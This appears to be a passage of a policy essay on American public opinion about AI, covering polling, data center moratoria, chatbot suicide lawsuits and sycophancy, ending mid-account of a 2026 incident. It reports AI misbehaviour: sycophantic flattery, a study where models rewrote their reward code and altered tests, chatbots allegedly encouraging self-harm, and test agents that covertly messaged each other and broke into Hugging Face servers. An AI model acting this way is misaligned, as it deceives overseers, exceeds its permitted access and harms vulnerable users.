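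A middle option makes a much bigger difference. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm, 53% chose more harm and 34% chose more good. Gallup also let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. So the public looks less hostile when it has a middle option, but also much less enthusiastic.

Closed lists also keep people from choosing a danger the pollster left out. ABC's list of five risks omitted misinformation, the top concern in the Clearer Thinking study, and Clearer Thinking's own list of 16 omitted data centers. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. In 2025 Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and their most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. This resembles the third item on ABC's list,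 which suggests that the fear of dependence didn't come only from the questionnaire.

More seriously, people's answers about different dangers aren't independent. Clearer Thinking ran a factor analysis, the technique Slovic used on hazards, and found that one factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers across all 16 concerns. Someone who worried a lot about plagiarism tended to worry about weaponized drones too. So when a third of Americans call extinction a high risk, their answers partly reflect a general dislike of AI.

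### Americans are among the most worried

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, tied with Italy for the highest share. The median was 34%, and South Korea's share was 16%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

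Americans live in the country with the leading AI companies, so familiarity evidently doesn't make people comfortable with AI. Trust in regulation may matter more. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. But these surveys measure a general mood, so they can't show whether people in Seoul or Delhi fear misaligned AI any less than people in Ohio do. They also predate the events of 2026.

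### The dangers pollsters hardly ask about

Alignment researchers worry that models will learn to chase high scores, deceive their overseers, underperform on purpose, escape human control, or gradually take over decisions that people used to make. The public has at least a rough sense of the last two risks. Most Americans want AI under human control, a third fear autonomous agents more than human misuse, and 62% see a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI.

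None of these polls included a question about the other three. Even Clearer Thinking's researchers, who searched for worries people had expressed online, listed nothing about AI deceiving the people who supervise it. Their list does include AI suffering, which came last by a wide margin. The public may well be unaware of deception and deliberate underperformance, but a lack of evidence is a weak basis for saying so.

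If pollsters asked Americans "How concerned are you that AI systems could deceive the people who oversee them?", most would probably say they were concerned, because most are concerned about AI in general and the question would have just given them the idea. It would be more informative to ask people what could go wrong when a company tests a new model, and count how many mention that the model might fake its results. It would also be useful to list several safety rules and ask which would still work if the model were trying to get around them.

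Voters can get a good law without understanding these failures, but their understanding matters when they decide whether the problem has gone away. If a company showed on television that its model stops whenever someone tells it to, most viewers would reasonably take that as good news about human control. But the demonstration wouldn't show whether the model had deliberately underperformed in its safety tests.

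## Data centers: the main target of public anger

Much of the public's anger at AI is now directed at data centers, the large warehouses full of computers where technology companies train AI models and run them for customers. Companies are building ever bigger ones. Residents have no say in what a model learns in training, but a data center usually needs permits from a county or town, and residents can attend the hearing.

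Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, has asked registered voters four times whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, about 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Over the same year, strong support fell from 13% to 4%. Republicans were less opposed than Democrats, but they still opposed data centers by 43 points.

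Data centers are also less welcome than nuclear reactors. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data center for AI in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Dread has to do with fairness as well as catastrophe, which may explain the difference. A data center can't melt down, but its neighbors put up with the building while a distant company keeps the profits.

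Pollsters who offer a neutral answer find less opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed in June and July, 14% were in favor and 25% were neither. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a think tank that wants more data centers built, reports 46% opposed and 26% in favor in August. The rise in opposition doesn't depend on the wording, though, since Annenberg's own figure was 49% four months earlier.

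Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026) cites a Pew poll in which living near one made little difference to people's views. This means that most people know data centers from the news, but their objections can still be about real harms, since a data center can raise electricity bills a hundred miles away.

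### What opponents say, and what they may mean

In April Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth worried about effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share worried about costs, such as higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution.

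AI itself came well down the list of opponents' reasons. According to The Washington Times (2026), 14% had generally negative views of AI and 13% had specific concerns about it. Andy Masley points out that some people may have given both answers, so the share who mentioned AI at all is between 14% and 27%. Masley, a writer, worries about advanced AI but has spent more than a year rebutting claims about its environmental damage. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about the data centers themselves, after years of alarming headlines about them, and admits that this conclusion suits him.

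However, people don't always know why they dislike something, and experiments suggest that some of the opposition is to AI itself. When ITIF's pollsters asked about building more data centers in the United States, supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points if the centers were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by 2 points if they were for training AI models. The buildings look much the same from outside in both cases. Researchers at the University of Virginia compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized survey. People weighed the good and bad points of the other three, but the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that they treated a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

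These findings are consistent if dislike of AI first made data centers unpopular and something else then increased the opposition. In Annenberg's surveys, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed at about 40% while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers, but almost as likely to oppose a nearby data center (60% against 64%). So growing fear of AI can't explain the rise. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a long essay on LessWrong, attributes the rise mostly to people following one another (an availability cascade, though the essay uses another name), AI becoming far more visible, and companies running out of places that welcome them.

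Public opposition to data centers has little to do with misalignment. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of 3,200 adults, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". Among everyone who didn't support a local data center, the median tax rebate that would change their mind was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. People who believed a data center would contribute to human extinction would presumably want more than $10,000, which suggests that most of these respondents had other concerns.

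### Water, the weakest complaint

Tech Policy Press' *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* cites a forecast that American data centers could use as much water as 10 million Americans by the end of the decade. That is about 3% of the population, so the country as a whole won't run out of water. But water is a local resource, so it makes more sense to look at one town.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons in 2021, according to records that the city released after going to court to keep them secret. The area is known for its cherries. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, and if an orchard needs about 2.5 feet of irrigation a year, then:

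355 million gallons ÷ 325,851 gallons per acre-foot ≈ 1,090 acre-feet

1,090 acre-feet ÷ 2.5 feet ≈ 436 acres of orchard

Orchards cover thousands of acres around the city, so Google used a modest amount of water compared with local farmers. But its 355 million gallons were 29% of all the water the city supplied, or about as much as 3,200 households use. Both comparisons are fair. Farmers there don't generally irrigate with treated city water, and a small utility may need new wells and pipes to serve one huge customer, even in a valley with plenty of water. The campus has grown since 2021. Newer cooling systems can recirculate their water, but doing so usually takes more electricity.

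Some of the best-known stories about water are misleading. The *New York Times* ran one under the headline "Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door", but Masley notes that it was about the construction of a data center, not the water the center uses in operation. A family with a dry tap has a real grievance either way, but limits on cooling water would not help them.

### Electricity bills, the strongest one

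PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects approved there in 2024 solely to connect private data centers, at a cost of about $4.3 billion. NationofChange reports that utilities are recovering more than 95% of this from all their customers rather than from the companies that requested the connections. Virginia's share was $1.9 billion, a little over $200 per resident, which customers will pay off over decades.

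Competition for power plants has cost more than the wires. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers, including some not yet built, added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

The public has still heard a lot of nonsense about electricity bills. One widely repeated claim is that data centers have raised them by 267%. Masley traces the figure to a Bloomberg article about wholesale prices, where it referred to a single point on the grid near a closed nuclear plant in New York. CBS News reported it as a rise in what consumers pay, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and others repeated it. At an event in Oneonta, New York, a resident complained that his bill had gone from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. He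 blamed data centers, but the two months are hard to compare because people run air conditioners in July.

More than half of the voters in a May Heatmap poll held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. That belief is roughly right about PJM's capacity costs but doubtful in many other places. Where the grid has spare capacity, a big new customer can lower everyone else's bills by helping to pay for the grid.

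Regulators can fix how costs are shared without banning data centers. Virginia has created a separate rate class for very large customers of Dominion Energy, the state's main utility. These customers must sign 14-year agreements and pay at least 85% of their contracted distribution charges even if they use less power, according to UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS*. If the AI boom ends early, data center owners will still owe much of the money that households would otherwise have to pay.

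### Noise, turbines and jobs

Cooling fans hum day and night, and backup generators are louder. The noise can make life miserable for people in the nearest houses, but it doesn't travel far. In open ground, a machine's sound drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a fan from 200 feet away to 1,600 feet cuts the level by roughly 18 decibels. Virginia Mercury's *Local governments race to attract data centers* (2026) says that local governments already have the means to control noise. A county that approves a data center next to a housing estate is mostly to blame for the noise problem that results.

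Data centers can do more serious harm through air pollution when developers generate their own power. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which the Southern Environmental Law Center links to heart and lung disease. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began running gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 without air permits, and the county approved 15 of them only in July 2025. Even Masley, who dismisses most complaints about data centers, counts Memphis among the biggest real problems of recent years. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a developer asked to build a gas-fired plant beside its data centers to power them.

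More developers may start to generate their own power from gas. Peter Gardett, who runs an energy research firm, told Heatmap that companies are doing this partly because it is hard to buy power on the grid without affecting what other customers pay. So a town that protects its residents' bills may end up with a power station and worse air pollution, unless it also regulates the turbines.

The complaint about jobs is largely correct. When Google announced a $15 billion project in New Florence, Missouri, the White House promised thousands of construction jobs but only hundreds of permanent ones. If there were 500 permanent jobs, the investment would be $30 million per job. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. Data centers do poorly on this measure because their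 business consists mainly of using power, but the measure matters where power is short.

Data centers can bring towns tax revenue in place of jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from its data centers. But state governments often give up a lot of revenue through tax breaks. Georgia estimates that it lost $2.5 billion this way in a single year, and Virginia estimates $1.6 billion.

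### The spread of moratoria

By August 2026, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers. Many of the measures are temporary bans. In May, more than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt project, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

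States have been slower. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026), she said she would have signed it if it had exempted a data center that the town of Jay had already approved for the site of a closed mill. Jay had struggled to find any other use for the site.

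On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a pause, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order instead of signing a bill for a different pause that the legislature had passed in June. The order halts state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Projects whose applications were already complete can go ahead. Texas, which usually competes for such projects, soon paused permits for large data centers too. Its governor, Greg Abbott, is a firm supporter of President Trump and has made sweeping proposals for regulating the industry (Teirstein and Yoder 2026, *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*).

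Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national halt. But Congress had made no serious move toward a moratorium when Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* appeared, shortly after the pause in Texas.

The value of a pause depends on what officials do during it. New York's environmental department is to study how to measure data centers' electricity and water needs and their effects on the surroundings, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. Adelson notes in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that the legislature's bill would also have required utility regulators to write new rules on rates. That was a sensible goal for the year, since the best-founded complaint about data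 centers concerns utility bills.

### Five to ten hours

Alignment researchers might welcome opposition to data centers for another reason. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, so fewer data centers could slow AI progress and leave more time for safety research.

Masley thinks a state ban on data centers would slow AI progress very little. He cites an estimate by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would probably delay progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked centers elsewhere, and the delay would be even shorter if they did.

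The number sounds like a joke, but some rough arithmetic of a similar kind gives much the same answer. A year has 8,760 hours. Suppose the state would have had 2% of the world's new computing capacity, that a tenth of this would have gone to training and research, and that half of all progress comes from added computing power:

8,760 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 9 hours

These shares are illustrative, and Narayanan may have reasoned differently. But even if the state were as important as Texas, with 20% of new capacity, and half of that capacity would have gone to research, the delay would be 438 hours, or about 18 days, which is not much time to solve alignment.

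Developers do move projects that meet resistance. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that went across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The 530 places with restrictions are a little over 2% of the country's counties and municipalities. Opponents have stalled or stopped more than $100 billion of projects by the University of Virginia's count, but some of those might have failed anyway. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the industry, says requests for large grid connections have passed a terawatt and that most are highly speculative. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, argue that old grids and slow grid connections threaten the data center boom far more than residents do.

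Masley also argues that the bans block the wrong data centers. He says frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses, and no local ban has yet stopped one. The centers that residents block would mostly have run finished models for customers, so ordinary people would get slower and more expensive AI while the companies went on training more powerful systems. If builders respond by spreading their computers across many smaller sites or going abroad, inspectors will also find it harder to know where anyone is training a dangerous model. The LessWrong essay warns especially about chips going to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

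He also fears that politicians will get credit for symbolic acts. A candidate who wants to ban data centers looks tougher on AI than one who wants safety rules for frontier models, and once voters think politicians have acted on AI, they may see no need for a second bill. This is plausible, but there is little sign of it so far. In both of Annenberg's surveys, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, even though local bans spread between them. The second survey ended five days after New York's order, so it can't show how voters react to a statewide pause.

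### The case for joining in

Others who want AI regulated find these fights more useful. The political scientist David Karpf sees them as a usable source of leverage, and the security expert Bruce Schneier considers them a legitimate start. The publication Transformer has treated them as a way into a wider politics of AI safety.

There is a reasonable argument for opposing data centers as a way to slow AI. Computing power is one of the few things AI companies need that the public can physically block. Researchers use it for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a real shortage would slow even the search for methods that need less of it. Campaigns against data centers also bring together conservatives and socialists who agree on almost nothing else, and the campaigners now know their local officials. If a government bans some data centers to prevent dangerous AI, it can extend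 the ban when it finds that the first one missed something.

That last step works only if preventing dangerous AI is the stated purpose. New York's order is about electricity, water and the surrounding area. A company that recycles its water, pays for its own power lines and keeps the noise down will have met every objection, and the state will have no grounds for asking what AI it trains there. European governments had the same problem with genetically modified crops, because they disliked the patents but could legally object only to the safety of the food.

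Opponents of data centers could instead ask states to make permits for the largest campuses conditional on outside testing of the models trained there, or on reports of serious incidents. But legislators can also write these requirements directly into laws on frontier models, as some states have done, and those laws would apply wherever a company put its computers. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) similarly argues from the left that moratoria won't give the public control over how AI develops.

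Masley himself says, however, that a national moratorium combined with strict controls on chip exports might be good policy. The United States has so much of the world's AI computing that such a ban could cause a worthwhile delay. It would also cost far more than anything a county can do, and voters who want cheaper electricity might not support it for long.

### Local harms and local rules

Data centers do real harm in some places. Residents of the PJM region are paying for them through their electricity bills, and people near the turbines in Memphis have good reason to worry about their air. Fears about water are mostly exaggerated, except where a small utility takes on a very large customer.

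The LessWrong essay reports that data centers poll worse than coal plants. Pollution from coal kills people, so it's hard to call the whole reaction proportionate. The objection that the country is rushing into AI is stronger than the objection about water, but stopping one data center does little to slow the rush.

Rules on who pays for the grid, how far cooling fans must be from homes and when turbines need permits are well suited to the harms they address. A general pause on construction is less well suited, though it can help a state that plans to write such rules but has none yet. These measures do almost nothing about misalignment, because they don't change what a model learns or who checks it.

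Most of the moratoria are too new to judge, and they are meant to be temporary. New York's runs out by July 2027. Virginia's rules on electricity rates attracted much less attention, but they require data centers to sign 14-year contracts.

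## Chatbots and children

The alarm about children and chatbots looks more like a traditional media panic than the anger at data centers does. It closely fits the first stage of Orben's cycle of technology panics. But unlike comic books, which were the subject of an earlier panic, chatbots can reply to their users. Several families say they found long conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide with a teenager who later died by suicide.

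### What the families allege

Character.AI lets users talk with bots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she claims that the company designed the app to pass itself off as a real person and even a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely after he started using it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which a bot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and presented killing the teenager's parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

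Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its bots' output. It cited lawsuits, rejected by courts, that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported. It also compared its bots to video game characters, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She wasn't prepared to call the output protected speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

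AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge got this wrong, given the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent games. Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's design determines its words, but the comparison with games is also weak. A game's writers decide in advance what its characters can say, whereas nobody at Character.AI wrote or read the replies that Setzer received.

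No higher court will decide the question in this case, because Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four others. They did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The 2025 ruling doesn't establish what caused the death either, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true.

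The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), which Matthew and Maria Raine filed after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework the previous September and came to treat it as his closest confidant. His parents allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame "deliberate design choices", including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner and tendency to affirm whatever the user felt.

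OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that, according to the company, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both accounts could be largely true. His history makes causation harder to prove, but it also made him the kind of user who most needed ChatGPT's safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 could become less reliable in long conversations.

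More cases followed, and in February 2026 a California judge ordered 12 of them coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five deaths at issue in the eight cases covered by the original motion, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Even a perfectly enforced ban on minors using chatbots would not have helped the three adults.

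Plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints over two days in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is only the plaintiffs' account so far, but if it holds up, OpenAI can't use the defense it used against the Raines.

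Eight of the new suits came from state attorneys general. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of using flattery to keep people talking and of collecting children's data without proper consent. In the same complaints, the states cite the danger of "rogue" AI agents, so their legal argument now combines harm to children with a risk that alignment researchers fear.

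### Character.AI shuts out minors and goes bankrupt

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. It added age checks and still let minors make short stories and videos. Lawyers for the families doubted that the policy would work well and worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a bot they had come to depend on.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The filing puts high costs first, which suggests that public anger alone did not destroy the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", left it short of cash. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) also cites competition from much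 larger chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Both founders had gone back to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

The bankruptcy did not shut the service down either. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform and will keep it running. The sale includes adult users' chat histories but not minors' accounts or data. A court hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8.

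An owner can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants. The new owner has promised to maintain safety standards, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. The court could still add them to its order.

### Counting users in crisis

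In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI's figure estimates how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how many were worse off for doing so. OpenAI didn't break the figure down by age, and it warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

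ChatGPT has so many users that many would die by suicide each year even if it were harmless. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show either that chatbots have raised the suicide rate or that they are safe. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, which nobody would notice in national statistics.

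Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and media, in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. With use this common, we should expect most teenagers who attempt suicide to have used one, even if companions have no effect on suicide. Inferring harm from that use alone would repeat Wertham's mistake about comics, which was to overlook how many children read them.

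Transcripts are better evidence than anything Wertham had, because a court can read what the chatbot wrote. If it helped a child plan a suicide, the product failed badly, even if nobody can prove the child would otherwise have lived. But suicide usually has several causes, so researchers will probably never get evidence about chatbots as clear as the evidence against thalidomide.

Some users report the opposite effect. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died. The finding is still a reason to be careful about cutting off access for people who have nobody else to talk to.

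### Dependence

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran one of the largest experiments on emotional dependence on chatbots. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The experiment also included no children and no group that went without a chatbot.

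Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, which helps show whether dependence on AI leads to mental health problems or the reverse. Mental health problems at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence didn't predict later mental health problems. This suggests that mental health problems lead teenagers to depend on AI more than dependence causes the problems. However, the study covered AI in general, not just chatbots, and severe harm to a few adolescents could easily be missed in an average over thousands.

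### Sexual content

Sexual content is the easiest of these harms to establish, since a transcript is enough. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and removed the passages. The next month two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of conversations in which adults used accounts registered to children to talk to Character.AI bots. They counted 296 instances of grooming or sexual exploitation. The testers were looking for harmful responses, so an ordinary child would probably encounter fewer, but a company has no good reason to let a bot do this at all, and forbidding it doesn't require a long-term study.

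### Schoolwork

Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students.

Research on how AI affects learning is limited. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, a November article in Education Week, covered a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

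An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, shows how the difference can arise. Some students practiced math with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Both groups did much better in practice than students without AI. When everyone took an exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The students who had gotten hints did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

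A ban stops both kinds of use in the classroom, but students can still get finished essays from a chatbot at home, which is probably the more harmful kind. A pause is still defensible while schools work out which tools help, as long as somebody is testing them. Los Angeles calls its measure a moratorium, which suggests that it is meant to be temporary.

### Trained to please

Flattery by chatbots is a concern for both child safety and AI alignment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and go along with what they say even when it is wrong or dangerous.

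On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it much more sycophantic. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

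A simplified example shows how a small change can do this. Suppose that training scores each answer as follows:

score = accuracy + *w* × approval

Suppose an honest answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own. If the total score is accuracy plus *w* times approval, the honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.75. Above that, training starts to reward flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the formula still counts accuracy.

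This was misalignment in the plain sense, because the developers didn't intend the behavior and it didn't serve users. It was also a real case of a model learning to win approval instead of doing its job, which was the concern behind the experiments on reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. Testing failed in a familiar way too. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

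In other ways the episode was much milder than what researchers fear. The flattery was obvious, and the company could reverse it within days. There is no sign that the model was hiding anything. A more capable system that optimizes for approval might learn to conceal its mistakes, and then users wouldn't know to complain.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether flattery in a model could lead to worse behavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattering users about politics, then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. The experiment shows that flattery can lead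 to worse behavior, but not that it usually does, because the rate was tiny and the researchers had deliberately rewarded cheating during training.

Users' attachment to a sycophantic system can also make it harder for a company to withdraw, even when the system itself does nothing to resist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly restored it for paying customers, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

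This does not show that the withdrawn update caused any of the deaths in these lawsuits. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and his parents blame the way the company had designed GPT-4o from the start.

### What the laws change

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal users and publish it. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if someone could reasonably think otherwise, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours for users they know are minors. They must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Legislators dropped parts of an earlier draft that would have required independent audits and discouraged operators from using unpredictable rewards to hold users' attention.

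Other rules and proposals differ mainly in what they act on.

| Rule | What it does | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Requires warnings, a suicide procedure and limits on sexual content | Design |
| Washington State's HB 2225, in force from January 2027 | Adds limits on manipulative techniques, such as excessive praise meant to deepen a minor's attachment | Design |
| GUARD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 | Would require age checks and keep minors off AI companions | Access |
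| City school bans | Stop students from using generative AI at school | Access |
| California's AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Would have kept companion bots from children if they might foreseeably put validation ahead of facts or safety | Design, and training in effect |

The vetoed bill came closest to addressing the alignment problem. A pop-up can't remove sycophancy, so companies would have had to change how they trained their models or stop serving children. Governor Gavin Newsom reasonably feared that the bill would lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors, since no developer can promise that a chatbot will never flatter a child. A law could instead require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results. Such a law would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, and it would protect adults too.

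### Real deaths and uncertain causes

The harm is real in that chatbots have given people in danger replies that no responsible adult would give. Courts have not yet decided whether those replies caused particular deaths, and nobody knows whether chatbots make young people as a whole more likely to die by suicide.

Demanding better safeguards is proportionate, especially since they are a small burden compared with the loss of a child's life. The claim that AI companions are ruining a generation goes well beyond the evidence. The focus on children has also drawn attention away from the adults who died.

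The new rules address sexual content fairly well and suicide risk partly. A procedure for responding to suicide risk helps only if the system recognizes the danger, including late in a long conversation. Age limits protect some children but leave the product unchanged for everyone else. So far, hardly any rules require companies to address sycophancy in training.

It is too early to tell whether the laws will last. From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not show what the chatbot wrote after a referral.

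## AI agents that escaped tests, and the extinction alarm of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. Neither company had meant its models to attack real targets. Alignment researchers had warned about such behavior for years, so the summer of 2026 offers a rough test of whether an event like this changes public opinion. A resignation at Anthropic in September complicates the test because it set off a separate alarm about human extinction.

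### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own, had to break into a piece of software and bring back secret data as proof. The agents weren't supposed to use the internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

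On July 8, agents that were stuck found a way to leave notes for one another in a system OpenAI used to install software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had shared more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

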